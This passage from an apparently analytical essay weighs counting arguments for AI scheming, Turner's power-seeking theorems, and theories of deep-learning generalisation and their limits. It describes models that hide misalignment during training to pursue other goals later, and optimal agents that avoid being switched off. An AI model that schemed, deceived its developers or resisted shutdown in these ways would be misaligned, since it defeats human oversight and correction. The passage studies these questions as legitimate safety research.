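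Arvan's argument still supports a weaker claim, that no finite set of tests logically rules out every misaligned function. But he also says that we would probably discover a misaligned model only after it had hidden its misalignment long enough to cause harm. That claim needs probabilities, and the number of functions doesn't determine them.

His proposed solution is to control AI as we control people, through police, military and social practices, but it has the same difficulty. Infinitely many functions also fit everything a police officer has done so far, including some in which the officer turns on the public next year. If the number of such functions made it unreasonable to trust a tested model, it would also make it unreasonable to trust the officer.

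His example of a model that starts lying on a fixed date also shows why no observation can settle the matter. He chose 1 January 2026, which has passed without any model gaining power over humanity, but the same function with a later date still fits all the evidence.

A related dispute concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for it in a 2023 report. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, whereas its developers intended only a few. Training that selects for good behaviour might therefore be more likely to produce a schemer than a model with the intended goals.

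Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that an argument of the same form would show that neural networks always overfit, doing well on training data and badly on new data, because far more functions overfit than generalise. Since networks do generalise, Belrose and Pope concluded that this kind of counting gives no reason to expect schemers.

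Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected to counting functions and argued that we should count settings of the weights, or programs, instead. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so this count predicts that networks generalise. Hubinger thinks it still leaves scheming a serious possibility.

Experimental evidence supports counting settings. Wilson cites work in which researchers drew weights at random until they found networks with low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. The settings that fit the data and generalise take up far more of weight space than the settings that fit the data but overfit.

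The total probability of schemers then depends on how complicated they are. Suppose, in Arvan's example, that a rule's probability halves with each extra bit in its description. The rule "tell the truth until a certain date, then lie" might need 25 more bits than "always tell the truth": 10 to describe the switch and 15 to name a day in the next century. Each such rule is then 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times less probable than "always tell the truth". There are about 36,500 possible dates, so together these rules are still about 900 times less probable. That is close to the factor of 2¹⁰ from describing the switch, because the number of dates almost cancels the factor of 2¹⁵ from naming one.

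The 10 bits are invented, however, and nobody has measured the corresponding figure for a real network. For a schemer, the figure would depend on whether the network can represent a long-term goal and a plan to hide it more simply than the behaviour the developers wanted.

Good performance on held-out data doesn't show that a model isn't a schemer, because a schemer behaves well on every input that resembles the training data. Belrose and Pope's parallel removes one reason to expect schemers, but it isn't evidence that there are none. That evidence would have to come from testing models on inputs unlike the training data, where models with equal loss can behave differently, or from examining the network's internals.

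### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) examines the share of reward functions for which an agent acting optimally would avoid being switched off.

Suppose the agent can accept being switched off, or stay on and then choose one of three other outcomes. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. "Switched off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the optimal agent stays on in the other 18. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, it would stay on for 99% of assignments.

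The general theorems extend this to environments where, after relabelling the outcomes, one choice leaves open every outcome that another does and some others too. They formalize an older argument that survival is useful for most goals. The proof is about optimal choices in decision problems, so it covers a chess program that plays perfectly as well as an ideal robot.

Turner later doubted that the theorems are very informative about trained systems, partly because training doesn't produce optimal agents. In a 2022 essay, he also argued that reward is a signal that changes a network's weights and need not become the network's goal. To get a probability from the theorem, we must also assume that the reward functions it counts resemble the ones developers use. If developers reward the agent for accepting shutdown, the 18 assignments in which it should stay on are irrelevant.

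After each token, a chatbot can end its answer or continue, and continuing leaves an enormous number of possible answers open. If we assigned rewards to finished answers at random, ending the answer now would almost never be optimal. But chatbots end their answers all the time, because developers reward answers that stop at a sensible point. So although the theorem is correct, we can't use its count of reward functions to predict what a trained model will do.

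Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to decision-makers that aren't optimal, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards many different outcomes. But to apply the extended theorem to a language model, we would still have to know which outcomes its training favours.

### Laws of training and older theory

Researchers disagree about what a useful theory of deep learning would look like. Simon and colleagues want it to resemble physics. They propose a "learning mechanics" that predicts measurable features of training, such as loss or sharpness. They value accurate predictions of average behaviour above rigorous bounds on the worst case, and they point to five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

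| Line of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Some simplified networks have exact solutions. | Networks without nonlinear steps learn the strongest patterns in the data first. |
| Infinite limits simplify the mathematics. | Depending on how its output is scaled, a very wide network either changes its internal features or barely moves them. |
| Simple laws describe overall behaviour. | Loss falls as a power of model size, and sharpness settles near 2/η. |
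| Theory can separate the effects of different settings. | The best learning rate carries over from narrow networks to wide ones. |
| Different systems behave alike. | Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. |

Most alignment theorems fail this standard. They establish that some bad prompt or unsafe program exists, but they yield no testable predictions about a typical model.

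The systems in the table are much simpler than frontier language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of those models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories are already useful, as with learning rates. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research on networks' internal mechanisms to biology, and research on models' behaviour and goals to psychology.

That comparison helps explain why the theory has so far contributed little to alignment. We can't tell from a network's sharpness whether it will deceive its users. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They hope it will eventually explain how features such as personas form during training, but their results don't do this yet.

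Wilson defends older and more general theory. Many researchers see two effects as mysteries of deep learning: networks that can fit random labels still generalise when trained on real ones, and adding weights beyond the number of data points can reduce errors. Wilson reproduces both with much simpler models. One is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, trained with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise because it uses the high powers when the data require them.

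According to Wilson, the compression bound explains all these cases, since it implies that a flexible model generalises if it fits the data and has a short description. Neural networks are more distinctive in that they learn their own measure of which inputs are similar, and in that a single pretrained transformer can learn an unusually wide range of tasks from its prompt.

Simon and colleagues agree that networks favour simple functions, but they expect the full explanation to depend on particular properties of deep learning and natural data. They write, "We do not believe these answers will be generic statements."

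The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the theorem from its premise. The theorem that compressible models generalise if they fit their data is generic and has a short proof, but researchers had to compress large transformers trained on text to discover that these particular networks are compressible. The bound is informative about language models only when combined with that finding. Finzi and colleagues' theory doesn't explain, as they acknowledge, why trained models contain so little information, but a theory of training might.

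### What general limits rule out

A generic theorem can therefore be very informative. The test on 10,000 fresh questions gives the tightest guarantee in this section, and it relies on an inequality that holds for coins and classifiers as well as language models. Because the inequality is so general, an auditor can use it without knowing how the model works.

General limits have the same advantage. The law of conservation of energy lets a patent examiner reject a perpetual motion machine without studying how it works. Likewise, suppose a company promises a detector that judges texts one at a time and catches 90% of machine-written ones while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones. A buyer who trusts an estimate of 0.2 for the total variation distance between the two kinds of text can reject the offer without examining the detector, because no detector with that false positive rate could then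 catch more than 21% of machine-written texts.

Such limits also continue to hold when technology changes. Rice proved his theorem in 1953, and it applies to programs that coding agents write today. If developers replace the transformer with a new architecture, a result about all stochastic maps will still apply, but one that depends on the transformer's dimensions may no longer be relevant.

A general limit can rule out a whole class of solutions and so direct effort towards the ones that remain. Kalai and colleagues' bound on false statements holds for every architecture, so developers who want fewer errors on arbitrary facts than it allows have to collect more data on rare facts or let the model depart from its training text. The theorem about rulebooks for AI-written programs still allows a gatekeeper that rejects some safe programs or imposes a time limit.

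How much a limit matters depends on whether anyone needs what it rules out. A company that runs programs from an untrusted AI may badly want a rulebook that admits every safe program and no unsafe one. The formula for reward training with a KL penalty implies that training can't remove a bad output completely, but in the classifier example with b = 0.1, the remaining chance of that output is about one in 5 × 10²³, and few users would need it to be lower.
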